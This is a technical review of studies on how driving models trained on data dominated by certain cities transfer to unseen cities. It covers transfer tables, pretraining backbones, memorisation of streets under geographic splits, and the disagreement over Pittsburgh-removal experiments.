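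A model that is too simple can fail even when the same rule holds everywhere. Suppose the braking distance in metres is the square of the speed divided by 100, which is 16 metres at 40 km/h and 100 metres at 100 km/h. A model that can only multiply the speed by a constant can't fit both. If 90% of the data come from city streets at 40 km/h and 10% from freeways at 100 km/h, a model trained with squared loss predicts about 26 metres on the streets and 65 on the freeways. Changing the mix of data reduces the error on one type of road but increases it on the other. A model that can square the speed gets both right with any mix.

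The model also needs enough examples. The argument applies to unlimited data, but if city B supplies only 1% of a small pool, the model may see too few of its signs to learn the rule. Some inputs may not appear in the pool at all. Recordings from sunny Phoenix, however many there are, don't determine what the model will do in snow. The missing examples can come from somewhere other than where the robot will work. If the right way to drive in snow is the same in Michigan and Denver, the model can learn it from Michigan recordings and use it in Denver.

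Alloula and colleagues tested how much a group's share of the training data matters by varying it from 0% to 100% while keeping the size of the training set fixed. One model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Changing the share of red and green digits made almost no difference, even when one colour was missing from this round of training, but accuracy on digits below five fell sharply when they became scarce. In medical imaging, the share of older patients made no difference to a chest X-ray model, but a skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when this round of training included none of them.

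A group's original share of the data did not reliably predict how much it would gain from more data. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally, measured only between examples with the same right answer. If the model represents two groups similarly, data from one can replace data from the other. Engineers could measure this for two cities before paying for more recordings, but the experiments covered only yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than driving.

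Broad earlier training may bring such representations closer together. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) added videos of people doing tasks to the training of robot models. The videos helped only when the models had already trained on a sufficiently varied mix of scenes, tasks and robots. In those models, the videos nearly doubled performance in situations that only the videos had shown. The analysis suggests that the varied training had led the models to represent human and robot movements similarly.

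## How much is lost in a city the model never trained in?

Researchers measure this loss by training a model in one city and testing it in another without further training. Some models lose almost nothing, while one planner's error rises almost tenfold. The measured loss depends on the model's task and on which score the researchers use as the baseline.

### Seeing

Koh and colleagues found almost no loss between New York and California on an easy recognition task. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, had already reported a larger loss on a harder task, drawing a box around each object. The researchers trained 3D detectors on recordings from San Francisco, on suburban recordings from Phoenix and Mountain View, and on both groups together, then tested them in both places. They reported a pronounced gap between city and suburb.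 The pedestrian results were puzzling, perhaps because the suburban recordings contained so few pedestrians. A detector trained in the suburbs may struggle downtown because the streets look different or because it has seen very few pedestrians, and this kind of test can't separate the two causes.

The objects themselves can also differ. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), differences in car size explained much of the loss. If a detector has learned that a car is about 4 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, a perfectly centred box of the learned size fills only 62% of a car that measures 4.8 by 1.9 by 1.7 m. In a test that requires 70% overlap, a common threshold for cars, this counts as a miss even though the detector found the car. Using the new country's average car sizes might fix many such errors without new recordings.

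*CityGen* has more recent results for cameras. A detector trained only in Singapore had a mean average precision of 10.2 in Boston, compared with 16.5 for one trained in both cities. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For another model, which labels a top-down view of the street, overlap with the correct labels was 43.5% after training only in Singapore and 76.0% after training in both cities.

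Part of this gap may come from the amount of training data, since the Singapore models had less than half as many training samples as the two-city models. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the detector's loss, though. In a version that also trained on artificial Boston-style images, halving the real Singapore data lowered the detection score only from 13.1 to 12.5. A more serious worry is that the two-city models may have already trained on the test scenes. *CityGen* describes the test as covering all the Boston scenes, and the two-city models as trained on the full dataset. If both descriptions are literally true, the measured gap overstates the loss.

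On the same split, the UniAD planner lost much less. Its L2 error was 1.05 m after training only in Singapore and 0.87 m after training in both cities, so Singapore-only training raised the error by about 20%. It also raised the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.44%. The models and scores differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that a planner can get a good open-loop score on nuScenes with little information about its surroundings.

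### Predicting other road users

A prediction model estimates where nearby cars and pedestrians will go from their positions and recent movements. The Shifts dataset (2021) tests such models in cities left out of training, and UniTraj (2024) tests them across whole datasets. Switching datasets changes more than the location, because each dataset has its own sensors, labelling rules and way of choosing scenes. Models' rankings on familiar data also may not reflect how well they handle another dataset, according to work cited in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026).

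*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related benchmark for planners that receive a list of objects instead of camera images. One of its two tracks tests planners on unfamiliar street layouts. Unfamiliar buildings, trees or light can't affect such a planner because they aren't in its input, so this kind of test can help separate the effect of layout from the effect of appearance.

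### From Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of planners that work from images. On nuScenes, they used LAW, a planner that also learns to predict how its internal representation of the scene will change as the car moves. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns images into features for the planner, was a standard Swin model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained each model in one city and tested it in both.

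| Trained in | L2 error in Boston | L2 error in Singapore | Collisions in Boston | Collisions in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.60 m | 5.86 m | 0.32% | 6.19% |
| Singapore | 1.11 m | 0.87 m | 0.62% | 0.58% |

Naeinian and colleagues divide a model's error in a new city by its error in the city where it trained. For the model trained in Boston, the ratio is 9.8 for L2 error and 19.3 for collisions. For the model trained in Singapore, the ratios are 1.28 and 1.07.

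These ratios compare one model in two cities, so they also reflect any difference in how hard the cities are to drive in. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) similarly notes that its realism scores depend on the city and therefore aren't comparable between cities.

The alternative is to keep the test city fixed and compare a model trained elsewhere with one trained there. In Singapore, the Boston model's error is 6.7 times the local model's, while in Boston, the Singapore model's error is 1.9 times as large. Boston to Singapore is still much the harder move, but the reverse no longer looks easy. A company that wants to know how its cars will perform after a move needs to compare a model's error in the new city with its error at home. The local comparison is more useful for judging skew, because it shows roughly how much local training data would have reduced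 the error.

An average error of 5.86 m is very large. The Boston model's path in Singapore was already 3.55 m off after one second. Drifting toward the wrong side of the road would hardly put a car that far off so soon, so the planner was probably also getting its speed badly wrong. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues' planner, which uses no cameras but was trained on data from both cities, has an error of 0.66 m in the results that Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) collected in *RoCA*.

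Other planners' errors rose far less in the same move between cities. The table gives L2 errors in metres, without any adaptation to the new city.

| Planner | Source | Trained in both cities | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW with Swin | Naeinian and colleagues | 0.69 | 5.86 | 1.11 |
| VAD-T | Yasarla and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| SparseDrive-S | Yasarla and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
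| UniAD | *CityGen* | 0.87 | not tested | 1.05 |

The teams calculated errors differently, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column. Even along a row, the two-city scores are only a rough baseline, because most come from tests in both cities together.

*VLP* (2024), a paper on training planners with the help of a language model, includes two more comparisons. UniAD's errors in the two directions were 1.24 and 1.05 m, against 1.03 m after training in both cities. VAD's were 0.86 and 0.78 m, against 0.78 m, so VAD lost nothing measurable in one direction. Fang, Cui and colleagues found a larger loss in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). Their SparseDrive model, trained only in Boston, had an error of 0.61 m there and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore.

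For most of these planners, therefore, the error in a city they never trained in ranges from unchanged to doubled. The ninefold increase was measured in only one planner, and each result in Naeinian and colleagues' paper comes from a single training run. A second run with different random starting values might have produced a smaller or larger increase.

### Four cities in NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also tested every pairing of NAVSIM's four cities. They used TransFuser, a planner that combines camera images with lidar, with a standard ResNet34 image backbone. The scores are PDMS, where higher is better.

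| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

In Las Vegas and Boston, the local model beat every model trained in a single other city. In Pittsburgh, the Las Vegas and Boston models both did slightly better than the local one. In Singapore, the local model scored lowest of the four, even though the other three had no left-hand traffic in their training data.

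The most likely reason is the amount of data. The Las Vegas model trained on more than 12 times as many hours of data as the Singapore model. Each model made 20 passes over its data, so the Singapore model also took only about a twelfth as many training steps and may not have trained long enough to drive well. The differences in Singapore are also small, and the test there uses only 13 recordings, about an hour of driving.

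Local data mattered more with some other backbones. One Singapore-trained model, whose backbone was pretrained on unlabelled nuScenes images, scored 58.2 in Singapore and between 24.7 and 42.1 in the American cities. This is much closer to what we would expect if a model trained on left-hand traffic learned little beyond driving on the left.

Compared with training on each city's data alone, training on all four cities raised the ResNet34 model's score by 19 points in Singapore and 23 in Pittsburgh, and lowered it by less than one point in Las Vegas. The small cities gained this much even though Las Vegas dominated the pool. Singapore still scored more than 28 points below Las Vegas. Part of that gap may be due to harder scenes in Singapore, where none of the models in the table did well.

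### Which direction is harder?

Naeinian and colleagues conclude that transfer from Boston to Singapore is consistently harder than the reverse. They suggest that models learn driving patterns from right-hand traffic that don't suit Singapore. In the NAVSIM table, however, which direction is harder depends on the baseline.

Whether Boston to Singapore or Singapore to Boston is the harder transfer depends on the baseline. Boston to Singapore is harder if each model is compared with its own score at home, because the Boston model loses 32 points in Singapore while the Singapore model gains almost five in Boston. If each is instead compared with the model trained in the test city, Singapore to Boston is harder. The Singapore model is 28 points behind the local one in Boston, whereas the Boston model does no worse in Singapore than the model trained there.

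The nuScenes results are also less consistent than the headline ratios suggest. Naeinian and colleagues tried LAW with 19 versions of the backbone. The L2 error was higher for training in Boston and testing in Singapore with 12 versions, and higher for the reverse with the other seven. In Yasarla and colleagues' tests, VAD-T did worse when transferred from Boston to Singapore, but SparseDrive-S did worse when transferred from Singapore to Boston. The two models' collision rates followed the same pattern.

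Driving on opposite sides of the road can't by itself explain why performance would drop more in one direction of transfer between Boston and Singapore than in the other, because the traffic is mirrored either way. Something else must also differ, such as the variety of the recordings, the difficulty of the streets or luck in training. On nuScenes, the amount of data is an unlikely cause, since the training sets are similar in size (2.1 hours for Boston and 1.7 for Singapore).

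A fleet operator whose model moves successfully from one city to another therefore has little evidence that a model trained in the second city would work in the first. These experiments also don't firmly support a rule such as "start in right-hand traffic."

### Does self-supervised pretraining shrink the gap?

The standard backbones learned from photographs that people had labelled, whereas self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. MAE, one of the methods that Naeinian and colleagues tried, hides parts of a picture and learns to redraw them. I-JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. DINOv2 learns to represent different crops of the same picture in similar ways. A backbone trained like this is meant to pick up the general structure of scenes and depend less on details peculiar to one city.

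The best-known result seems to confirm this. With an I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes images, the ratio of error in Singapore to error in Boston fell from 9.8 to 1.20. The collision ratio fell to 0.75, meaning the car collided less often in Singapore than in Boston.

These ratios improved partly because the new model drove worse in Boston, where it was trained. Its L2 error there was 0.79 m, against 0.60 m with the standard backbone, and its collision rate was 0.65%, about twice the standard backbone's. But it also did far better in Singapore, where its L2 error was 0.95 m instead of 5.86 m.

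However, only a few versions show the improvement. The next table lists some of the L2 errors, in metres. "Wide" images keep more of the camera's original shape than square ones. A "frozen" backbone stays unchanged while the planner trains, and a "tuned" one continues to learn.

| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
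| Swin, ImageNet labels | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide, tuned | 0.70 | 1.24 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| MAE, nuScenes, wide, tuned | 0.84 | 3.50 | 1.65 | 2.92 |
| DINOv2, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 0.92 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.83 |

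The version with the ratio of 1.20 fails when trained in Singapore, with an error of 2.50 m in Singapore itself and 3.50 m in Boston. With square images, the same method transfers very well from Singapore to Boston but badly from Boston to Singapore. Each of the 19 backbones had an error above 3.3 m in at least one direction, so none transferred well both ways.

Of the 18 self-supervised versions, only the two I-JEPA models with wide images had an error below 3.5 m when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. Nearly all the others improved on Swin's 5.86 m, but a path that is several metres out is still useless. Each version was run only once, so there is a serious possibility that the best of the 18 owes its large lead over most of the others to luck.

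A ratio near 1 can mean that a model does badly in both cities rather than that it transfers well. In the DINOv2 row, the ratio from Singapore to Boston is 1.11, but the error was more than three metres in each city. With ImageNet pretraining, the DINOv2 planners had errors of about 2.6 m even after training in both cities, so their training probably had a problem unrelated to geography.

Several other details make the favourable result hard to interpret:

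- Naeinian and colleagues pretrained the backbone on nuScenes images and don't state that they left out the test city. If Singapore's images were included, the backbone had already seen its streets, though without any driving examples from there.
- The self-supervised backbones also have a different architecture from Swin and ResNet34, so the comparison changes more than the pretraining.
- An appendix table gives the favourable model's error in Boston as 1.38 m instead of 0.79 m, which would lower the ratio from 1.20 to 0.69. Some nearby entries in that table repeat figures from the Singapore test, so the mistake may well be in the appendix.

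On NAVSIM, the benefit of pretraining depended on lidar. When TransFuser had lidar and trained in Singapore, all 12 backbones pretrained on nuScenes did worse than ResNet34 in the American cities, by 5 to 23 points on average. Results were better without lidar, where one MAE version raised the average score in unseen cities by 5.3 points after training in Boston, 4.4 after Pittsburgh, 3.4 after Singapore and 2.9 after Las Vegas. This is the study's most convincing evidence for pretraining, because the same version helped in all four cases. But the gains are small compared with the differences between cities.

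The March 2026 abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* claimed that pretraining improved NAVSIM scores by up to 4% for all four training cities. A later abstract, on a page dated 16 June, is worded more cautiously and fits the March tables much better. It omits the ratios of 9.77 and 1.20, reports large reductions for only "some" of the methods pretrained on driving images, and limits the NAVSIM gains to "several" settings.

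Two other papers suggest that pretraining can help. *The Constant Eye* (2026) reports that three types of planner did much better on unfamiliar-looking images when they used a frozen DINOv3 backbone, a successor to DINOv2. *GeoWAM* (2026) describes a planner that learned to drive only from NAVSIM and was then tested on nuScenes. Pretraining on the geometry of scenes in driving videos cut its L2 error from 1.28 to 0.89 m and its collision rate from 0.24% to 0.12%. But NAVSIM and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore, so this did not test the planner in a new city.

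Good pretraining probably helps somewhat, especially for planners that use only cameras. But the evidence doesn't show that I-JEPA, or any other method, reliably makes up for a city missing from the training data.

### What else changes with the city

A move from Boston to Singapore changes the side of the road people drive on, the street layout, the buildings and the traffic at once. Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't separate geography from weather, lighting and season.

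*The Constant Eye* isolates one of these changes, appearance, by using generated images to alter the look of a scene while leaving the layout almost untouched. Planners often did much worse in its benchmark, even though the correct path was essentially the same. An unfamiliar appearance can therefore worsen planning without any change in traffic rules, but this benchmark can't measure how much of the loss in Singapore is due to appearance.

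Conditions also vary within a city. In Fang and colleagues' test, the Boston model's collision rate was 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. Traffic keeps left in all three districts, so the side of the road can't explain the fivefold difference. These rates are 10 to 51 times the model's 0.01% rate in Boston, but the ratios are unreliable because 0.01% of even the full set of 4,819 nuScenes test samples is only about half a collision.

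These results have limited implications for a commercial fleet because the experiments used so little training data. A nuScenes model trained only in Boston learned to plan from about two hours of driving. A commercial fleet in one city will record many situations that don't come up in two hours, and some of them will resemble ordinary situations elsewhere. But a model trained on that fleet's data may also learn the city's habits more thoroughly. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

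Training in one city and testing in another is the extreme case of skew, because the training city has a share of 100%, the test city has a share of zero, and the effective number of sites is one. Most commercial pools include several cities. The four-city NAVSIM model is closer to that situation. It got about 6% of its training hours from Singapore and scored 59.9 there, compared with 41.0 to 45.3 for the models trained in one city.

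But the four-city model had more data of every kind, so its higher score can't be credited entirely to the Singapore recordings. To measure what a city's own recordings contribute, researchers have to leave only that city out of a mixed pool, as Poh and colleagues did with Pittsburgh.

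## Does the model learn to drive, or learn the places it has seen?

Recordings from a city can help a model there in two ways. The model may learn skills that also work on other streets, such as how to follow a tight bend. Or it may memorise the streets themselves, and handle one bend well because the pool contains many drives through it. Robotaxis cover the same streets every day, so a shared model has many chances to memorise them. Memorisation can help on those streets until the layout changes, but it doesn't help at unseen sites. It also inflates test scores in the cities that dominate the pool.

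To distinguish driving skill from memory of places, researchers use a geographic split, in which no test location appears in the training data. The standard splits of the main driving datasets put different drives in the training and test sets, but many test drives follow the same streets as training drives.

### Maps drawn from memory

The effect is easiest to see in online mapping, where a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor data, without a stored map. In *StreamMapNet*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much ground the standard training and validation sets share. About 85% of the validation area in nuScenes also appears in training, as does 54% in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities. Because the road stays the same, a mapping model can recognise a place from training and reproduce the map it learned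 there. The overlap matters less for a model that detects cars, because different cars are on the street the next time.

When Yuan and colleagues trained and tested three models on a nuScenes split with little overlap, all three lost about half their accuracy. StreamMapNet's mean average precision fell from 62.9 to 33.9, MapTR's from 48.7 to 20.9 and VectorMapNet's from 40.9 to 18.0. (Here, a predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true one, with limits from 0.5 to 1.5 metres.)

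*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also compares new streets in familiar cities with new cities or districts. On nuScenes, the model MapTRv2 scored 72.7 on the standard split, 26.2 on new streets and 21.4 in new districts, so most of the drop came from changing streets. A new city would probably be harder than these new districts, because training always included at least one district of Singapore and the model had therefore already seen left-hand traffic. On Argoverse 2, the corresponding scores were 65.3, 55.2 and 45.5, a drop of about ten points at each step.

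In one example, MapTR drew from memory a side road that didn't appear in any of its camera images and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. The version trained on the geographic split missed both.

Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split but by at most 0.7 on new streets. A fleet that keeps recording the same few streets could similarly see scores rise on those streets and make almost no progress elsewhere. The extra images were more repetitive than a fleet's would be, though, because they were taken fractions of a second from the existing ones, while new drives along the same street would at least bring different weather and traffic.

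Models lose accuracy on a geographic split partly because they can't rely on remembered places, and partly because streets far from any training drive tend to have less familiar layouts. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) separated these two effects in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping*. For every test scene, they measured the distance to the nearest training scene and how closely its map matched the most similar one in the training set. They then compared near and far scenes whose layouts were equally familiar.

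On the standard nuScenes split, MapTRv2's typical error was still about 25% larger at places more than five metres from any training scene. Across four models, the increase ranged from 24% to 57% on nuScenes and from 7% to 22% on Argoverse 2, probably because the models had memorised places in the training data. But across individual scenes, error correlated more strongly with how unfamiliar the layout was (0.57) than with distance from the training scenes (0.38). Training on recordings of similar roads in other cities could therefore recover some of the accuracy that models lose on new streets.

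Training on scenes with nearly identical layouts may even reduce accuracy slightly. When Hubbertz and colleagues removed such scenes from the training set, accuracy rose on most splits, but removing the same number of scenes at random never helped.

### Planning on familiar streets

The mapping results may not carry over to planners, because choosing a path may not require an accurate map. Poh and colleagues tested whether they do. They found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Their geographic split cuts this to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in the training, validation and test sets. The new training set has 83,945 scenes, almost as many as the old one.

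They trained one version of each planner on the standard split and another on the geographic split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The standard version might have trained on other drives along the same street, but the geographic version had not.

Three of the four planners use sensors. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. DrivoR compresses the images into a short summary, proposes a set of paths and scores each one (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026, *Driving on Registers*). The fourth planner, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's own motion and driving command, so it can't recognise a place. The scores for DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages of three training runs on each split, while those for DrivoR and Ego-MLP come from a single run on each.

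| Planner | PDMS, standard split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns show that the standard split helps the planners with sensors only where one of its training drives had passed within five metres in nearly the same direction. If it simply taught better driving, it would help everywhere. LTF's negative figure means that the geographic version did better elsewhere, but that result depends on about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

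The difference between the two kinds of place also appears within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, so the mix of cities doesn't explain it. The exception is DrivoR in Boston, where the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The test is inconclusive in Las Vegas because that city dominates the standard training set, and only 41 of its 3,264 comparison scenes are away from the training drives. An operator with a skewed pool would likewise have few unfamiliar streets left for testing in the city that supplies most of its data.

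The planners benefit from having trained on a place, even if they haven't trained on the exact scene. The standard version of DiffusionDrive led by about seven points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by 6.9 points on scenes where it had trained only on a different drive through the same place.

Most of the lost points come from scenes that score zero. DiffusionDrive scored zero on 5.4% of the scenes after standard training and on 10.6% after geographic training, and those extra failures account for almost five of its six lost points. Some of these failures were small errors. On one Pittsburgh street, DiffusionDrive and LTF planned a path a few decimetres too far left, which put the car just off the road and cut the score from 98 to zero. About half of DrivoR's lost points come from road exits of less than half a metre. Larger exits are more worrying, and they account for almost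 half of DiffusionDrive's lost points.

Poh and colleagues assigned whole areas to training or testing, so the training data in the geographic version may also lack neighbouring streets built in a similar style. A training drive past a test location lets the model memorise the place, but it also gives the model an example of the local kind of road. The comparison can't separate these two effects using driving scores alone.

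### Roads no camera can see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also learn to map their surroundings, and those maps provide more direct evidence of memory. About 65% of the mapped area is outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true maps on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

After standard training, DiffusionDrive's road overlap was 0.65 in the hidden area and 0.66 in the visible area. After geographic training, it was 0.48 and 0.54. A model can often predict that a road continues out of sight, so it could reach 0.48 in the hidden area without having memorised the place. Lane centre lines are harder to predict. For these, the standard version scored 0.35 in the hidden area, slightly higher than its 0.32 in the visible area, while the geographic version scored 0.10 and 0.13.

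These planners use only the current moment's sensor data, so they can't have picked up the hidden lanes from data recorded a few seconds earlier. The obvious explanation is that they memorized the place. In one scene, the geographic versions drew a piece of road where the standard versions correctly drew none, apparently because the standard versions had learned the labels for that spot.

The mapping task doesn't cause the planners to memorise places. When Poh and colleagues removed it from training, DiffusionDrive still lost 5.5 points on the geographic split, compared with 5.6 before, and LTF's loss grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a mapping task, also did worse on that split.

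Planning got worse on nuScenes too. On a geographic split, SparseDrive's mapping score fell by 59%, its average L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The two splits have different test scenes, so harder scenes may explain some of this change.

The same problem may affect tests that train a model in one city and try it in another. If a model trained in Boston is tested there on streets from its training set, its Boston score is too high. Part of the drop in its score in Singapore then occurs because the streets are new to it, and that part would also occur in an unfamiliar area of Boston.

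### Driving from old recordings

Löwens and colleagues tested how well a planner could drive on NAVSIM with knowledge of a place but no view of the current traffic. They stored DrivoR's internal summaries of images from training drives, each with the car's position and heading. At test time, they replaced the camera images with up to ten summaries from earlier drives within 20 metres of the car. The planner also received the car's current motion and driving command.

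This planner scored 91.1 PDMS, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. With only one earlier drive, it still scored 89.8. The summaries showed the road but not the vehicles and pedestrians currently on it, and the planner compensated partly by driving slowly where traffic was usually dense. It could also infer part of the answer from the car's motion, because a car already braking for a red light will probably keep braking for the next four seconds.

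The method did much worse in Bench2Drive, where the planner has to complete whole routes and react to other vehicles. The memory-based planner's driving score was 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras, and it finished only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction.

Knowing the place is therefore almost enough for a top score on NAVSIM, but ordinary planners may not get their scores this way. Löwens and colleagues gave their planner a store of memories and the car's exact position. An ordinary planner would have to store the streets in its parameters and recognise them from the images. To test whether DrivoR does this, the team removed a city from its training data.

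### The Pittsburgh dispute

Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR with and without data from Pittsburgh and tested both versions there on NAVSIM version 2. The version trained without it did slightly better, with an EPDMS of 42.7 compared with 39.0. Removing two simulated towns from Bench2Drive's training data barely changed the driving score in those towns, which was 61.0 with their data and 61.2 without. The team concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's high scores.

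Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and LTF, but tested them on NAVSIM version 1. Both models lost about 11 PDMS points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities.

| | Löwens and colleagues | Poh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | DrivoR | DiffusionDrive and LTF |
| Test images | Recorded and re-rendered | Recorded |
| Surrounding traffic | Reacts to the car | Repeats its recorded movements |
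| Training data kept | About 80% | 91% |
| Pittsburgh score with its data | 39.0 EPDMS | 85.8 and 79.4 PDMS |
| Pittsburgh score without its data | 42.7 EPDMS | 75.0 and 68.8 PDMS |

The disagreement may come from the choice of planner, since DrivoR may rely less on memory than the others. It still relies on memory to some extent. In the geographic-split experiment, it lost 9.1 points on Pittsburgh scenes where a training drive had passed, compared with 1.4 elsewhere in the city. That loss occurred on recorded images with only some of Pittsburgh's streets missing from training, so leaving out the whole city would probably do some damage too.

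The re-rendered images in the second stage of NAVSIM version 2 could also hide the effect of memory. A model may fail to recognise a street from them, or its remembered path may not suit the new starting position. But the first stage uses recorded images, and the final score combines both stages. When Poh and colleagues tested their planners on the first-stage scenes alone, removing Pittsburgh from the training data lowered DiffusionDrive's score there by 19 EPDMS points and LTF's by 16. If DrivoR's score fell nearly as much in the first stage, it must have risen considerably in the second to end up higher overall.

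Training length may also matter. According to the supplement to *Driving on Registers*, DrivoR's developers made 25 passes over the training and validation data for version 1, and ten passes over the training data alone for version 2. If the two later teams followed these recipes, the DrivoR model in the Pittsburgh removal had fewer chances to memorise streets than the one in the geographic-split test.

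The two teams' figures for how much data remains after removing Pittsburgh are hard to reconcile. By Poh and colleagues' count, 77,269 of 85,109 training scenes remain, or 91%. Including the validation scenes would lower that only to about 90%, well above the 80% that Löwens and colleagues report. The teams may have counted differently or removed different recordings. But removing more data would normally make a model worse, so this difference is unlikely to explain why DrivoR improved.

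The small gain of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance. The Pittsburgh part of the version 2 test has 174 recorded starting scenes from 19 drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's 19-point loss on those scenes runs from 12 to 29 points. Chance would be much less likely to turn a true loss of 15 points into a gain.

Löwens and colleagues' result is good evidence that DrivoR doesn't need recordings from Pittsburgh to get its usual score there on the two-stage test. It doesn't show that planners in general drive without relying on memorized streets. Poh and colleagues found that two other planners do much worse on recorded scenes from a city missing from training, which is compatible with Löwens and colleagues' result.

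### Streets or local driving?

The 11-point loss from leaving Pittsburgh out of the training data can't all be due to the model not having memorised the city's junctions. The model also has no examples of local driving habits and may have seen fewer narrow roads.

Ego-MLP, the planner without sensors, gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss doesn't depend on seeing the surroundings. It can't recognise a street, but it still lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh when the city's data were missing. It lost only 0.4 in the other cities, so the smaller training set is probably not the reason. More likely, typical speeds and turns in Pittsburgh are a little different. The other planners' remaining loss of seven or eight points could come from not having memorised the city's streets, or from buildings and layouts unlike those elsewhere in the pool.

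The geographic split suggests that the specific streets matter a good deal. Training still included other parts of Pittsburgh, yet DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points at places in the city where a standard training drive had passed, and LTF lost 7.7. The test scenes differ from those in the removal experiment, so subtracting one result from the other would be misleading. But recordings from the rest of Pittsburgh weren't a full substitute for recordings from those places. A fleet's model can therefore do badly in some neighbourhoods even when their city has a sizeable share of the pool.

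The simplest way to narrow the dispute would be to train DrivoR with and without Pittsburgh and test both versions on the recorded Pittsburgh scenes that Poh and colleagues used. If leaving Pittsburgh out lowered the score by about ten points, that would suggest the two-stage test explains the disagreement, while no loss would suggest the planner does. One pass over the training data takes about an hour on four A100 processors, according to *Driving on Registers*, so a ten-pass run would take less than half a day.

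A fuller experiment would also separate the effect of seeing the test streets from the effect of seeing other driving in the same city. It would use DrivoR and LTF, because both can run without lidar, which the re-rendered scenes lack. Each planner would train on three pools of equal size: one with all of Pittsburgh, one with Pittsburgh except the test streets, and one without Pittsburgh. The researchers would repeat each run several times and report scores on recorded and re-rendered scenes separately. The difference in scores between the first two pools would show how much a planner gains from having seen the test streets, and the difference between the last two would show how much it gains from driving elsewhere in Pittsburgh.

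## Is skew toward one warehouse or customer the same problem?

A dominant customer sways the shared model as a dominant city does, by supplying most of the examples, but the model may learn different mistakes from it. A robotaxi drives along thousands of streets in its home city, while a picking arm stays at one workstation and may record the same kind of bin under the same lamps for years. The arm's recordings can contain a huge range of products but almost no variety in the surroundings.

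There is little direct evidence. Driving models have been tested in new cities, but there are no comparable tests for warehouses, only experiments with robot arms in laboratories, a few company papers and one small test of inspection cameras.

### What changes from one client to the next

The packing-robot maker Ultra explains on the website of Physical Intelligence, a developer of general-purpose robot models, why online orders have been so hard to pack automatically. The workflow, items, soft packaging and surrounding machinery all vary. Clients' buildings also differ in lighting, bins and floor layout. Conveyor timing matters too, because an arm that has six seconds per item can retry a failed pick but may not be able to if it has only three.

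Some clients need different hardware. The fashion retailer Zalando ships shoes in two-piece boxes whose lids fall off easily. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Zalando preps roll-out of 50 AI powered Nomagic robots* describes custom grippers that hold each box from two sides to keep the lid on. A model may learn little from recordings of such a gripper about lifting a bag with a suction cup.

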